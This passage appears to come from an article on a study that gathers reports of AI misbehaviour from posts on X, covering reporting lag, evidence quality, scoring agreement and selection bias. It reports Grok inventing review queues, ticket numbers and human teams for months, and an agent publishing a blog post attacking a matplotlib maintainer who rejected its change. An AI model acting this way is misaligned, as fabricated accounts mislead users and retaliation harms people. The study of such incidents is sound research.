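Collecting posts faster cannot shorten the time it takes a user to notice a problem. Another user reported that for months Grok had invented review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that supposedly handled suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. A program that found this post within a minute would still have been months behind the first false statement. To measure the full lag, a researcher would need the date of that statement, which a screenshot of the message in which Grok finally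 admitted this may not include.

The posts are useful for research on releases because many name the product involved, and some name the version, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 Thinking. News articles often leave out these details. But the collection covers only five months, so right truncation is severe. A model released on 1 February 2026 could show a delay of at most 39 days.

The evidence also varies in quality. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared conversations highly reliable because users cannot alter them, but anyone can fake a screenshot. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotional posts and ordinary errors. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, with a weighted κ of 0.77 compared with 0.70. Weighted κ penalises large disagreements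 more than small ones.

Still, 516 of the 698 incidents had the minimum qualifying score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 only 30. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its proposed change. The maintainer wrote about the incident himself, and the agent's owner later shared the agent's instructions, so outsiders had unusually good evidence.

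Using X instead of news stories also replaces one selection bias with another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage is skewed towards failures that are novel, emotional or deadly, and misses technical incidents in which nobody dies. They chose X partly because many of its users work with AI or follow AI safety, and are therefore likely to recognise strange behaviour by a coding agent and know how to document it. But a user who has died can't post, someone who trusts a chatbot's bad medical advice has no reason to post a screenshot, and someone the police arrest after a false face-recognition match has no conversation to share.

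Even experts find some failures hard to notice. The researchers found no clear cases in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached its answer, possibly because users rarely spot such discrepancies. A long delay before discovery would look the same in their data as no reports at all.
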